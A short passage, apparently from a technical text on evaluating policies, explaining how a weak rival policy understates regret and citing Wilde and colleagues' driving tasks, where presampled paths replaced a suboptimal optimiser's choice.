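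A poor rival policy makes the regret look smaller than it is and can hide a failure. Wilde and colleagues had a similar problem in their driving tasks, where a standard optimiser sometimes missed the best available path. They sampled other paths in advance and used one of those whenever it scored better than the optimiser's. A tester can likewise replace the rival with a comparison policy that scores better.
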